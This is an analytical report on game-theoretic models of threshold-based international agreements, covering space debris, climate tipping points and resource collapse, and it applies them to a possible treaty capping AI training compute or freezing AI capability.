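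Proposition 7 is the last step in the argument from debris to treaty. Higher foreign taxes on a nation's satellites lower both *Q̄* and *β*, which makes the inequality easier to satisfy. The paper adds a condition for the part about leaving the treaty that is unnecessary, because anything that relaxes one form of the inequality must relax the other.

A more serious problem is that the paper defines *b*(*Q*) as the benefit of one more unit of abatement but uses it in the payoff as the total benefit. Because *b*(*Q*) falls as *Q* rises, a nation in this payoff is worse off whenever another nation cleans up the orbit. The term with *β* therefore raises the catastrophe loss needed to sustain a treaty. The everyday benefits of a cleaner orbit should lower it, as they do in Barrett's model.

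The function *b*(*Q*) should not fall in the first place either. A nation's total benefit is proportional to *z*², and *z* rises with *Q*, so each unit of abatement is worth more than the last. Removing debris makes satellites safer and attracts more of them, so more satellites benefit. However, *Averting 'Gravity'* also cites earlier research showing that debris removal can worsen congestion by encouraging launches. In the two-nation example, removing one unit of debris lowers the total by only 0.71 units, because new satellites replace some of it.

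With the total benefit in the payoff, the argument about *β* no longer works. Taxes can raise or lower what a nation gains from abatement, depending on how crowded the orbit is. What survives is the effect on *Q̄*. At the threshold, the survival rate is fixed at 1 − *kD̄*, so the required abatement is:

*Q̄* = *d*(1 − *kD̄*)*R* + *D*₀ − *D̄*

National rules reduce *R*, the fleet size operators want, and so leave less for the treaty to do. Legacy debris has the opposite effect because each unit of it adds one unit to *Q̄*. As long as the cost of abatement rises faster than its benefit, legacy debris also raises the catastrophe loss needed for the treaty to hold.

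Jain and Rao recognise this burden and compare it to how large carbon stocks make removal policies harder. They argue that the extra regulation more than makes up for it. But regulation can only prevent the debris that active satellites would have produced. Suppose the threshold in the two-nation example is at *kD* = 0.5. Raising *kD*₀ from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the required abatement, also multiplied by *k*, from 0.2 to 0.6. Grounding every satellite would reduce that by only 0.2.

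Their advice to begin with national rules and build towards a treaty may still be good. But it doesn't depend on a large stock of debris, and the algebra gives no reason to wait for one.

### Smaller treaties with side payments

An earlier debris model had no threshold and still found treaties with more than three members. Singer and Musacchio (2010), in *Model of an International Environmental Agreement Among Asymmetric Nations*, considered one measure, removing satellites from orbit at the end of their working lives. They gave 12 nations unequal shares of launches, based on recent records, and assumed that each would benefit in proportion to its share. Treaty members could pay one another.

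Of the model's 4,096 possible coalitions, 1,280 were stable. The best of these had six members and achieved 46 percent of the abatement that full cooperation would bring, while the largest had eight members and achieved only 30 percent. In the six-member coalition, the largest launcher paid the other five to abate more than they would have for their own sake.

Singer (2012) later found similar results for two other sets of nations in *An International Environmental Agreement for Space Debris Mitigation Among Asymmetric Nations*, a thesis that reprints the journal version of the study. With seven nations, the best coalitions had four members and closed 65 percent of the gap between no treaty and full cooperation. With 15 nations, they had five members and closed 37 percent.

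So differences between nations, combined with side payments, can have some of the effect that a threshold has in Barrett's model, but they don't produce full participation. A larger stock of legacy debris wouldn't produce it either, even if it made each disposal more valuable. Singer and Musacchio note that when the benefit of one disposal rises, abatement rises by the same proportion whether nations have no treaty, form the best coalition or cooperate fully. The treaty would therefore remove more satellites, but still the same share of what full cooperation would remove.

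The assumed benefit is also rather sensitive to how future damage is discounted. Both versions value one disposal at $1 million, drawing on a debris model by Andrew Bradley and Lawrence Wein in which the risk to satellites rises slowly for centuries and then steeply. Singer reaches that figure by discounting future damage at 4 percent a year in the near term but only 0.1 percent beyond 300 years, an approach few governments take in their planning.

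### A large stock and no treaty

Earth's orbit offers a test, because legacy debris has been building up there since the 1950s. *New Avenues of Space Sustainability* (Chen, Pal and colleagues, 2026) reports about 47,280 tracked objects, of which only about 15,800 are working satellites. Everything in orbit together weighs more than 17,400 tonnes. SpaceX's Starlink satellites made 148,696 manoeuvres to avoid collisions between June and November 2025, nearly three times the 50,666 that Turyshev gives for the same months of 2024.

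Most of the long-term danger comes from inactive objects. Turyshev cites a European Space Agency (ESA) risk index that attributes 96 percent of the risk in low orbits to them, and about two-thirds of the total to spent rocket stages. ESA's simulations show that debris in low orbits would keep increasing even if all launches stopped.

No binding debris treaty has followed. A 1972 convention makes states liable for damage their space objects cause, but Chen and colleagues stress that it doesn't oblige anyone to remove debris. Liability for a collision in space also depends on proving fault, which is seldom possible when nobody can identify the object that did the damage. Space agencies have had shared guidelines since 2002, but ESA (2026) describes the policy documents based on them as non-binding and says each nation and operator is left to implement them. ESA judges current compliance too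 low to keep orbits usable in the long run.

Scientists described the runaway process in 1978, so operators have little excuse for not knowing about it. *Space Sustainability* (2026) concludes that they have recognised the problem in principle for decades but have found it "economically rational to ignore in practice".

National rules have become stricter, which appears to fit the chain that Jain and Rao propose. Since September 2024, the US Federal Communications Commission has required the low-orbit satellites it licenses, if they will re-enter the atmosphere uncontrolled, to leave orbit within five years of finishing their missions. The previous guideline was voluntary and allowed 25 years. ESA adopted a five-year limit for its own projects in 2023.

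But it is hard to attribute the change to legacy debris, because traffic was growing so fast at the same time. ESA (2025) reports that in some heavily used bands, active objects are now about as dense as debris. In the corrected model, crowding by active satellites made nations want to charge fees, regardless of the amount of legacy debris. Compliance figures are also ambiguous, because some of the improvement comes from large constellations that fly low enough for air drag to bring dead satellites down within 25 years anyway. ESA finds that only 57 percent of satellites heavier than a tonne that have finished their missions since 2020 are in orbits low enough for them to come down naturally within that time.

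Two sudden additions to the debris stock are a better test than its slow growth. In 2007, China destroyed one of its own satellites in a missile test, and in 2009 a working American satellite hit a dead Russian one. *The Wicked Problem of Space Debris* (2026) attributes a pronounced jump in the debris count to these events. They didn't lead to a binding treaty. The review suggests that without binding coordination, serious action may have to wait for a crisis, such as a local chain of collisions, that changes how governments see the problem. If so, action depends on a shock that people notice, and the stock could grow for a long time without causing one.

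The missile test also points to the security rivalry that Jain and Rao leave out of their model. They concede that a nation might accept a catastrophe because a rival wants to avoid it. Growing debris hasn't stopped such behaviour. In November 2021, Russia destroyed its satellite Cosmos 1408, and Turyshev reports that the fragments accounted for more than 1,700 Starlink manoeuvres in six months. But Jain and Rao also suggest that nations whose militaries depend on satellites may take more care of orbits than the model assumes.

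A large stock of debris without a treaty counts against the claim that a stock is sufficient, but doesn't decisively refute it, since a defender can always reply that there isn't enough debris yet. Jain and Rao don't estimate how much would be enough, and they leave the question of which nations meet their condition to future research. In the two-nation example, even the misprinted condition requires enough legacy debris to destroy 96 percent of satellites by itself. No busy orbit is anywhere near that level, and a treaty would have little left to save in an orbit that reached it.

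The paper also assumes that everyone knows where the threshold is. Jain and Rao think uncertainty about it may harm cooperation less in orbit than on climate, partly because scientists understand debris growth better and partly because nations would have reason to regulate even without a threshold. But in the model as written, legacy debris gives them no such reason, so a debris treaty would depend on a known threshold about as much as Barrett's climate treaty does.

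## What happens when nobody knows where the threshold is

In practice, nobody knows exactly where the threshold is. The treaty in Barrett's model holds when countries are unsure how large the loss from a catastrophe would be, but it usually collapses when they don't know how much restraint would prevent one.

### Why a small breach stops being decisive

Take the 20 countries from Barrett's example again, with *b* and *c* equal to 1, a known threshold of 600 units and a catastrophe that lowers each country's payoff by 500. If the other 19 supply exactly their shares, a country that supplies one unit less than its share causes the catastrophe, so its last unit is worth at least 500 to it.

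Suppose the countries know only that the threshold lies between 550 and 650, with every value equally likely. Within that range, each additional unit of abatement lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. The country that supplies the unit gains 5 points from the added safety and 1 from gradual benefits. But if every country abates 32.5 units, enough to guarantee safety, the last unit costs each of them 32.5 points, so each would gain by abating less.

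Each country would like to stop at 6 units, where the cost of another unit equals its benefit. But 20 countries abating 6 units each reach a total of only 120, far below 550, so the extra abatement doesn't make them safer and they drop to 1 unit each. Each ends up with a payoff of −480.5. If they had all abated 32.5 units, each would have received about 122.

In general, let *F*(*Q*) be the probability that a total abatement of *Q* is enough. Each country maximises its expected payoff:

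*bQ* − *cq*²/2 − *X*[1 − *F*(*Q*)]

If the solution lies inside the range of uncertainty, the country stops where *cq* = *b* + *Xf*(*Q*), where *f*(*Q*) is the probability density, or roughly the chance that the next unit is the decisive one. The countries acting together would continue until *cq* = *N*[*b* + *Xf*(*Q*)], because they count the benefit to all *N* countries. With a known threshold, *F* jumps from 0 to 1 at a single point, and the treaty depends on that jump. With an uncertain threshold, *F* rises gradually, so a country that cheats a little adds only a little to the danger.

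Barrett points out that uncertainty about the threshold can increase the abatement that countries ought to supply while reducing what they do supply. In the example, the total that is best for the countries jointly rises from 600 to 650, but the total they actually supply falls from 600 to 20.

### When there is a hard upper limit

A uniform distribution, in which every value in a range is equally likely, leaves countries something to aim at. Everyone knows that 650 units is enough, so the safety value of extra restraint vanishes abruptly at that point. Countries can treat this upper limit as if it were the threshold, provided that falling one unit short would hurt each of them enough:

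*X* ≥ (*Q*max − *Q*min)(*cQ*max/*N* − *b*)

Each country must also prefer doing its share to giving up. This condition is the same as for a known threshold, but with *Q*max in place of *Q̄*. The last column of the table gives the larger of the two requirements.

| Threshold | Full safety is best for the group if *X* is at least | Each country does its share if *X* is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 600 exactly | 50 | 420.5 |
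| 590 to 610 | 55 | 590 |
| 550 to 650 | 78 | 3,150 |
| 500 to 700 | 150 | 6,800 |
| 450 to 750 | 262.5 | 10,950 |

These figures are this report's own recalculation from Barrett's equations, and some differ from the ones he prints. For a threshold between 590 and 610, he puts the loss needed for coordination at 8,703, but his own formula for how much a country would abate gives 590. The figures in that row of his table equal the requirement for giving up altogether multiplied by 20, the number of countries, which looks like a mistake. The printed figure greatly exaggerates the harm done by a little uncertainty. The discrepancy is smaller for the widest range, where he prints 13,323 instead of 10,950, so his broader conclusion still holds.

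Coordination still tolerates only a little uncertainty about the threshold. With a loss of 500, it works only if the range of possible thresholds is no wider than about 17 units, or 1.4 percent either side of 600. A larger loss allows more uncertainty. The treaty in the bottom row holds with an uncertainty of 25 percent either way if the loss is 26 times what would be needed with a known threshold.

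This qualification matters a lot for AI because some people expect the catastrophe to be human extinction. Barrett notes that if the loss were effectively unlimited, each country should restrain itself whatever the others did. An unknown threshold therefore doesn't rule out a training treaty among governments that all believe the loss would be enormous. It is a much bigger obstacle if governments expect a bad but limited disaster, or disagree about its size. Barrett's model assumes that all countries have the same beliefs, but a single sceptical power could break a real agreement.

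Most distributions also lack a hard upper limit. On a bell curve, the chance that the next unit is decisive tapers off gradually, so there is no obvious place to stop. Barrett finds that countries may still coordinate on reducing the risk, but only if the loss is large, the uncertainty is very small and there are few countries.

### What players do with an uncertain threshold

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested the theory on 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, who played a game in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to 20 poker chips for the group, the first ten at €0.10 each and the rest at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member. If the group bought too few, everyone lost €15. Before buying, each player proposed a group target and pledged a contribution, but neither was binding.

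With the threshold at 150 chips, players who shared the burden equally would each end up with €12.50, not counting a separate €20 that covered possible losses. If nobody bought any chips, each would lose €4.

When the threshold was known, eight of ten groups reached it. In each of the other two, one player bought far fewer chips than promised. When the loss was a random amount between €10 and €20, all ten groups reached the threshold. When the threshold was a random number between 100 and 200, nine of ten groups bought so few chips that catastrophe was certain, and the tenth had a 93 percent chance of it. When both the loss and the threshold were random, seven groups were certain to fail and the other three had at least an 80 percent chance of failing.

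In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested how much uncertainty cooperation can survive by adding three narrower ranges for the threshold, each with another 100 students. Their theory predicts that cooperation will fail once the range is wider than 15.8 chips. An expensive chip costs €1 and returns €0.05 to its buyer. If the range is 10 chips wide, the chip also cuts the chance of losing €15 by 10 percentage points, which is worth €1.50, so the buyer gains. If the range is 20 chips wide, the reduction in risk is worth only €0.75, and the buyer loses money.

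| Threshold | Average target proposed | Average total pledged | Average total bought | Players who kept their pledge | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 exactly | 152 | 147 | 151 | 98% | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | 158 | 151 | 154 | 80% | 4 of 10 for certain; the rest had a 30–80% chance |
| 140 to 160 | 161 | 151 | 117 | 55% | none |
| 135 to 165 | 163 | 154 | 113 | 46% | none |
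| 100 to 200 | 166 | 158 | 77 | 18% | none for certain; one had a 7% chance |

Cooperation broke down between the second row and the third, as the theory predicted. Players facing more uncertainty proposed and pledged slightly more but contributed much less. According to the questionnaires, players given a narrow range for the threshold used pledges to signal their intentions, while those given a wide range used them mainly to get others to contribute. A government that saw only the proposals and pledges would have thought the most uncertain groups were the most committed.

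In this game, players cooperated when the threshold was within about 3 percent of its expected value and failed when it could be nearly 7 percent away. Those percentages don't apply to other problems, because the dividing line depends on the stakes. If the loss had been €150, cooperation could in theory have survived a range of 158 chips.

An uncertain threshold may still encourage some cooperation. Many players bought the ten cheap chips, and Hurlstone, White and Newell's *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals, and the prevention of dangerous climate change* cites an earlier experiment in which players cooperated more with an uncertain threshold than with none.

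Real uncertainty is worse than the laboratory version in that there is no agreed probability distribution for the point at which AI becomes catastrophic. The students knew the odds, and even watched a computerised wheel pick the threshold. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* found that uncertainty was particularly damaging when players didn't know the probabilities either.

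### A sharp cap and a moving danger

In Barrett's coordination game, the prospect of catastrophe deters states from crossing the threshold. A cap on training compute sets a precise legal limit, which helps states detect a breach, but precision alone does not create that deterrent. States will know that a run slightly above the cap breaks the law without necessarily causing any harm.

Barrett jokes that governments could solve the climate problem by building a Doomsday Machine, programmed to cause a catastrophe at a chosen concentration of greenhouse gases. The machine would make an arbitrary limit dangerous to cross. A compute cap carries no such automatic penalty, so a treaty would need another way to punish a breach.

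The dangerous amount of compute also falls over time, because better algorithms get more capability out of the same computation. Suppose researchers halve the compute needed for a given capability every year. If a treaty capped training at one-eighth of the dangerous amount, the dangerous amount would fall to the cap in three years, even if everyone complied. Negotiators would have to estimate both how much compute is dangerous now and how fast that amount is falling.

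Even the speed of AI progress is hard to measure. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. According to the summary of the results in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic's models were improving at roughly twice their previous pace, and AI assistance accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. The estimated pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and dropped to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

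If AI is speeding up AI research, the existing stock of capable models is helping to reduce the compute needed to reach the threshold. The stock has no such role in the simple extension of Barrett's model. A larger stock could also make the threshold harder to locate, because past rates of progress become a poor guide to future ones.

### Whether building more reveals the threshold

Someone who thinks dangerous capability helps a treaty hold might argue that experience will reduce the uncertainty about where the threshold is. Each model that the world survives rules out one possible location. Eventually the remaining range might be narrow enough for countries to coordinate.

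The Magdeburg game can be used to estimate the risk of learning this way. The following calculation is original. It uses the version with the widest range and counts each expensive chip the group doesn't buy as a step towards danger, with catastrophe equally likely to begin at any of 100 steps. The group takes one step at a time and finds out after each whether it is still safe. After *s* safe steps, the next has a one in (100 − *s*) chance of causing catastrophe. A player gains €0.95 by not buying a chip and stands to lose €15, so another step remains attractive until only about 16 are left. The players would then stop out of self-interest, but the chance of catastrophe before they reach that point is about 84 percent.

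Surviving earlier steps might not provide even that much information. If every step carried the same risk, regardless of how many had been safe before it, a long safety record would provide no information about the next one. The case for waiting therefore depends on warning signs that appear before the catastrophe and show how close it is.

Hurlstone and colleagues tested such a warning on 240 people at an Australian university. Groups of six had ten rounds to contribute to a common fund. At first they knew only that the threshold was between $0 and $240. In round six, some groups received an unexpected announcement that narrowed the range.

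| Information about the threshold | Average total contributed | Average chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Known to be $120 | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 42% |
| Narrowed to $84–156 | $109 | 38% |
| Narrowed to $108–132 | $124 | 61% |

The narrower warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game. It also seems to have made groups safer, though with only ten groups in each condition, the difference from 42 percent could be chance. Only two of the ten groups that received it reached $132, the total that guaranteed safety, which works out to $22 a player. So a late warning can revive cooperation, at least partly, if it is precise enough. This warning was also true, free and visible to everyone at the same time.

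Tests of AI models, or evaluations, are the closest equivalent for a training treaty. Their advantage over waiting for disasters is that developers can run them on a new model before releasing it. If capability grows smoothly, results from successive models may also show a trend that governments can project forward. Incidents could add evidence of what people or models do outside the laboratory, which tests can't provide. But an incident shows that one kind of harm has become possible, and gives little indication of how far away a much larger one is. For example, the satellite collision of 2009 didn't reveal how much more debris would start a runaway chain of collisions.

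A biological test in November 2026 shows how much an evaluation can establish. On 9 November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced one model under two names, with stronger safeguards on Fable. The company judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a commentary on the company's test results.

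The results Mowshowitz quotes are mixed. Graders estimated that reproducing participants' work without Mythos would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Of 32 participants in two scenarios, 27 said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without Mythos. But no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still made pervasive errors of judgement, such as overestimating how new an idea was. Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic had not made clear what kind of higher score would have triggered the threshold.

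The test is therefore fairly good evidence that the danger point was still ahead, but it doesn't show how far ahead. Mowshowitz expects that someone will eventually find a way around the models' weaknesses and produce a step change, and writes, "I am not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance." That might not require a new training run. If users found a better way to work with a finished model, a compute cap would not stop them, and a test done before the model's release could miss the change.

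Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists a similar problem among the limitations of its assessment of misalignment, the risk that models pursue goals their developers didn't intend. The report says relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Barrett similarly worries that climate warning signals can miss some thresholds, raise false alarms about others, and appear only once stopping in time has become expensive.

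Mowshowitz also thought it unlikely that such an incremental improvement had taken the world past the threshold. That is a reasonable judgement about one model, but when the threshold is uncertain, repeating it for each new model defeats a treaty. If each model adds only a small risk, a government can always conclude that the next one is worth having. States could agree to stop at the capability of existing models, which the world has survived so far, much as Barrett's countries can aim at the upper limit of a uniform range. But they would keep to that limit out of self-interest only if the danger of the next step seemed to outweigh its benefits.

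Evaluators can disagree about whether a threshold has been crossed, even when a company has defined it in writing. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic counts progress as dramatically accelerated if it is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and if automation is a plausible cause. The company said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, whose colleagues at METR did the assessment, thought the company had already met it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had crossed its early-warning threshold by mid-July, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

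Anthropic had also revised its thresholds for automated research and novel weapons since its previous risk report. The new thresholds may be better, but the change makes it harder to tell whether a model is closer to danger than its predecessor. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also conclude from METR's tests of public models that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

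Rival governments would also need to see the same evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it did so to avoid helping other developers. Even the researchers who saw that evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways. A government with access to such data might become more certain where the danger begins, but its rivals would have to take its word for it and might suspect it of choosing a threshold that suited itself.

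## Why preventing a crossing is easier than reversing one

Whether governments would honour an agreement to stop at today's level of AI depends partly on what stopping lets them keep. Diekert (2017), in *Threatening thresholds*, finds that a stock can help people hold back without an outside enforcer only if it is a stock of benefits they can safely keep enjoying. Once a harmful stock has crossed a threshold, undoing the damage can take more cooperation than a self-enforcing treaty can deliver.

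### A status quo worth keeping

In Diekert's model, several users share a resource such as an underground reservoir. Rain refills it every period, but if total use ever exceeds a threshold, saltwater seeps in and ruins it permanently. The users don't know the threshold, only that their highest total use so far, *s*, did no harm. Each of the *N* users can take its usual share, *s*/*N*, or take more and risk ruining the reservoir.

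Users can learn where the threshold is only by taking more, and even then they learn very little. If the reservoir survives, they know that the new level is safe, but not how close they came to the threshold. In *Threatening Thresholds*, an earlier version of the paper, Diekert (2015) compares them to people walking towards a cliff in the dark. Several small steps are no safer than one large step over the same distance, and they delay the reward. Users who want more therefore increase their take once and, if the reservoir survives, stay at the new level.

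How much more users take depends on how much they already have. A user who takes an extra unit keeps all of it, while everyone shares the added risk of collapse, which encourages recklessness. But a user with a larger safe share has more to lose and less need of an extra unit. If that share is large enough, the user prefers not to take more, as long as the others don't either.

Diekert works through an example in which the reservoir holds 1 unit, the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and each user's benefit is the square root of what it takes. If users value next period's benefits at a fraction *β* of this period's, staying put is an equilibrium once:

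*s* ≥ (*N*(1 − *β*) + *β*)/(*N*(1 − *β*) + 3*β*)

With ten users and *β* equal to 0.8, the safe level must be at least 0.64. The table applies his formulas to several starting levels.

| Safe level so far | Best for the group | What ten separate users do | Chance that they ruin the resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | raise use to 0.40 | use everything | 100% |
| 0.4 | stay | raise use to 0.83 | 72% |
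| 0.5 | stay | raise use to 0.75 | 50% |
| 0.6 | stay | raise use to 0.67 | 17% |
| 0.64 or more | stay | stay | none |

Users may deplete the reservoir immediately even when the starting level is valuable. If a user expects the others to empty it, its best reply is to take what it can, so immediate depletion is an equilibrium at every starting level. But caution is fairly robust in the example. Diekert finds that, for a wide range of starting levels, a user does better by holding back even if it thinks there is a 50% chance that all the others will take what they can.

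In this example, a high safe level also makes the next unit riskier because it leaves a smaller range where the threshold could be, but that is only part of the explanation. Under the same equations, users would still have a reason to stop once they had enough even if every extra unit carried the same risk, however many had already proved safe, provided that no user could take too much at once.

This result gives reason to be less pessimistic about unknown thresholds. In Barrett's model, countries are heading for catastrophe and must contribute to avoiding it, so when they can't tell how much is enough, they stop contributing. In Diekert's model, resource users are already safe and only have to refrain from taking more. They know their present use hasn't crossed the threshold, even if they don't know where it is.

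### Stopping at the edge

Suppose the users do know the threshold, but at least one would gain by crossing it. Wagener and de Zeeuw (2021), in *Stable Partial Cooperation in Managing Systems with Tipping Points*, ask whether a treaty among some users can prevent the crossing, and whether one can reverse it afterwards.

Their simplest model has *n* users polluting a lake. As long as total emissions are no more than 1, the stock of pollution settles at the same level as emissions. Above 1, the lake tips into a worse state and the stock settles *b* higher. To restore the lake, the users then have to cut emissions to 1 − *b*, not just back to 1. If *b* is greater than 1, no cut is enough. Each user's payoff is the logarithm of its own emissions minus *c* times the square of the stock, so *c* measures how much users mind the pollution.

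With ten users and *b* at 0.9, pollution matters so little when *c* is below 0.0938 that the group does best to let the lake tip. From there up to 0.5, the best total for emissions is exactly 1, and above 0.5 it is lower. Users acting separately will respect the limit only if *c* is at least 0.377. Below that, one of them gains by emitting more and putting up with a dirtier lake.

A coalition can fill part of the gap between 0.0938 and 0.377. Its members act as a single user, which leaves fewer separate decision-makers and makes the limit easier to hold. Two members are enough just below 0.377, and seven are enough down to 0.233. Coalitions of two to seven are stable in the ranges where they are needed, because the lake would tip if one member left.

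Below 0.233, keeping the lake from tipping takes a coalition of at least eight. In a coalition of eight, each member emits about 0.04 units while each of the two outsiders emits 0.33. A member that leaves gains more from its higher emissions than it loses when its departure tips the lake. Stable coalitions therefore fill about half of the gap. Wagener and de Zeeuw find a similar pattern in Barrett's own model.

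They play down the remaining half, arguing that tipping does little harm there. That would be true if users kept cooperating after the lake tipped, but their own equations suggest that cooperation would break down. At *c* = 0.2, no coalition is stable. Each user's payoff falls from −2.50 under full cooperation at the threshold to −6.77, equivalent to losing almost 99 percent of the emissions it could have had at the threshold. If all users kept cooperating, tipping would lower the payoff by only 0.50. Free riding accounts for the rest of the fall, so cooperation would still bring large gains after tipping, even though no treaty could secure them.

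### Getting back

After the lake has tipped, the ten users have to cut their emissions from 1 to 0.1 to restore it.

| | Preventing the crossing | Reversing it |
|---|---|---|
| Worthwhile for the group if *c* is at least | 0.094 | 0.830 |
| A stable coalition can do it if *c* is at least | 0.233 | 1.379 |
| Users can do it without a treaty if *c* is at least | 0.377 | 2.131 |
| Largest stable coalition | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

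Reversal is harder because it requires much more restraint, and users will restrain themselves that much only if they care several times as much about the pollution. Coalitions are no weaker in the second column, and the largest stable one is, if anything, slightly bigger.

Suppose *c* is 1. Ten users acting separately can hold the lake at its threshold without a treaty. If they let it tip, it recovers only if all ten cooperate, but each would then gain by leaving the agreement. Recovery is possible and would make everyone better off, but no self-enforcing treaty can bring it about. Wagener and de Zeeuw call such a change physically reversible but "socially irreversible".

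The simple model overstates the difficulty of reversal because users choose a single level of emissions and keep to it forever, so those who restore the lake stay at 0.1 even after it has recovered. Wagener and de Zeeuw also study a more realistic model, in which emissions can change over time, and reversal is still harder than prevention. In their main example, ten users can keep the lake clear without cooperating if *c* is at least 1.69, but restoring it without cooperation takes a *c* of about 6.

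If *c* is 2 in that example, eight of the ten have to cooperate to restore the lake, but no coalition is needed afterwards to keep it clear. So users don't always have to form a new coalition after a recovery to prevent a relapse, although Li, Crépin and Lindahl (2024) write that they do in *The Economics of Tipping Points*, a survey of this research. In such cases an emergency treaty could be temporary, but Wagener and de Zeeuw leave a fuller analysis of the whole sequence to later work.

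The social irreversibility disappears when the simple model has two users instead of ten, with *b* still at 0.9. Whenever restoring the lake is worthwhile, either both users will do it without an agreement, or each prefers to stay in a joint agreement because leaving would end the clean-up. An AI treaty that depended mainly on the United States and China would be less exposed to this problem, as long as no one else could undo their work.

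### Whether a growing stock attracts members

Most models of changing membership suggest that fewer countries join a treaty as harm builds up, which would remove one possible advantage of a late treaty. Rubio and Ulph's *An Infinite-Horizon Model of Dynamic Membership of International Environmental Agreements* lets countries join or leave in every period as pollution accumulates. In the model, each unit of pollution does more harm when the stock is larger. Legacy debris would affect nations' incentives only if its damage accelerated in the same way.

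The acceleration strengthens each member's reason to abate, but it makes the treaty smaller. Members abate only if there are enough of them to make it worthwhile for the group. Any country beyond that minimum can leave without changing what the others do, so it leaves. As the stock grows and the damage worsens, abatement becomes worthwhile for a smaller group, so the minimum falls. In simulations with 50 countries, Rubio and Ulph find that membership stays at two or three when damage costs are high, which is when cooperation would achieve the most.

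*The Size of Stable International Environmental Agreements* (Wagener and de Zeeuw, 2011) gets larger coalitions by letting members share the cost of developing clean technology. With five blocs of countries and average technology, all five cooperate while the stock of pollution is below about 390, four cooperate between 390 and 605, and three cooperate above that. The paper concludes that countries should negotiate early, because a high stock is harmful in itself and also rules out the larger treaties. If the technology is expensive but very effective, a coalition can grow from three blocs to five, though this happens because abatement is shrinking the stock. The model assumes that countries don't foresee these changes in membership.

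Tipping points can weaken climate cooperation. *Two Margins of Climate Cooperation* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) models regions that can join or leave a climate coalition as the world warms. Coalitions shrink as temperatures rise, mostly because emerging and developing regions leave. The threat of tipping makes regions more cautious but also makes free riding more attractive. In the simulations the second effect is larger, so the coalition shrinks and total emissions rise. The coalition tends to shrink again if tipping happens.

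In the lake model, by contrast, tipping made large coalitions stable. The results probably differ because Cai and colleagues make the chance of tipping rise gradually with temperature, so one member leaving doesn't decide whether tipping happens. Diekert cites a more hopeful model by Miller and Nkuiya, in which a risk that depends on users' own behaviour makes coalitions larger, sometimes large enough to include every user.

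A treaty can also save money by starting early. *Dynamic cooperation with tipping points in the climate system* (Schmidt, 2017) presents a model in which countries that don't cooperate put off cutting emissions until the last minute, each hoping that others will do it. Spreading the work over time is much cheaper because costs rise steeply with the amount done in any one period. That saving gives countries an extra reason to cooperate, but it shrinks the later they begin.

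The main exception, Colombo and colleagues' finding that membership can grow over time, fits the distinction between harmful and beneficial stocks. The treaty they model builds up a public good, a stock that countries want, like the safe water in Diekert's reservoir.

### Freezing AI or rolling it back

An AI freeze would stop states from training anything more capable than today's models. A rollback would make them give up models or hardware they already have. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would roll back the size of training runs but leave existing models in use, so in capability terms it is closer to a freeze.

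A rollback is harder to negotiate than a freeze because governments have to give up a capability they already have, rather than forgo a new one. The temptation to cheat also grows as a rollback succeeds, since a state that secretly kept a powerful model would gain more from it once its rivals had deleted theirs. Nobody can recall weights that a developer has released. Governments that wait for proof of danger may therefore have to negotiate a rollback because a freeze is no longer enough.

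Diekert's argument for staying put applies to AI only if today's systems are useful enough to weaken the temptation to build more capable ones. In his model, a collapse destroys only the shared resource, so the value of that resource determines how careful its users are. An AI catastrophe could destroy far more than the benefits of AI, so governments would have plenty to lose even if existing models were useless. The usefulness of those models matters more for its effect on temptation, since a government that already gets most of what it wants from them has less to gain from the next one.

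Diekert assumes that each extra unit is worth no more to a user than the one before, which may not be true of AI. If capable models speed up AI research, or if a lead in AI brings military power, the next step could be worth more than the last. The temptation to leave the status quo would then grow as the status quo became more valuable.

Diekert's users are also identical and share the safe benefits equally. A freeze would preserve the strongest state's lead, so that state would have much more to protect than one that was behind. A lagging state might be more like the users who start at 0.2, with too little at stake to hold back. Sharing access to existing models could narrow the difference without training new ones. Having fewer parties would also help, since the safe level that Diekert's example requires falls from 0.64 to 0.43 with two users instead of ten and the other numbers unchanged.

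The present level must also stay safe, and for AI this is the more doubtful condition. In Diekert's model, a level of use that has been harmless stays harmless. Li and colleagues contrast this with a threshold that moves at random, where no level is ever completely safe because the same use might be disastrous under worse conditions. Existing AI models are more like the second case, since people keep finding new ways to use them and more chips let people run more copies. A freeze on training would not stop either trend.

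Harm can also appear some time after the crossing. Diekert shows that users then still take at most one step, but the delay reduces the expected loss from that step and weakens the reason to stay put. Suppose the ten users think there is a 10 percent chance in each period that an earlier step will turn out to have ruined the reservoir. The safe level at which they hold back then rises from 0.64 to 0.71, because they have less of a future to protect. A government that suspected today's AI had already crossed the line might see less point in a freeze for the same reason.

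Diekert also considers a resource whose capacity keeps growing, as the supply of AI chips does. Users who trust one another can stop at a safe level while capacity continues to rise above it. But he warns that the incentive to grab the resource also grows, so users who don't trust one another have strong reasons to move first.

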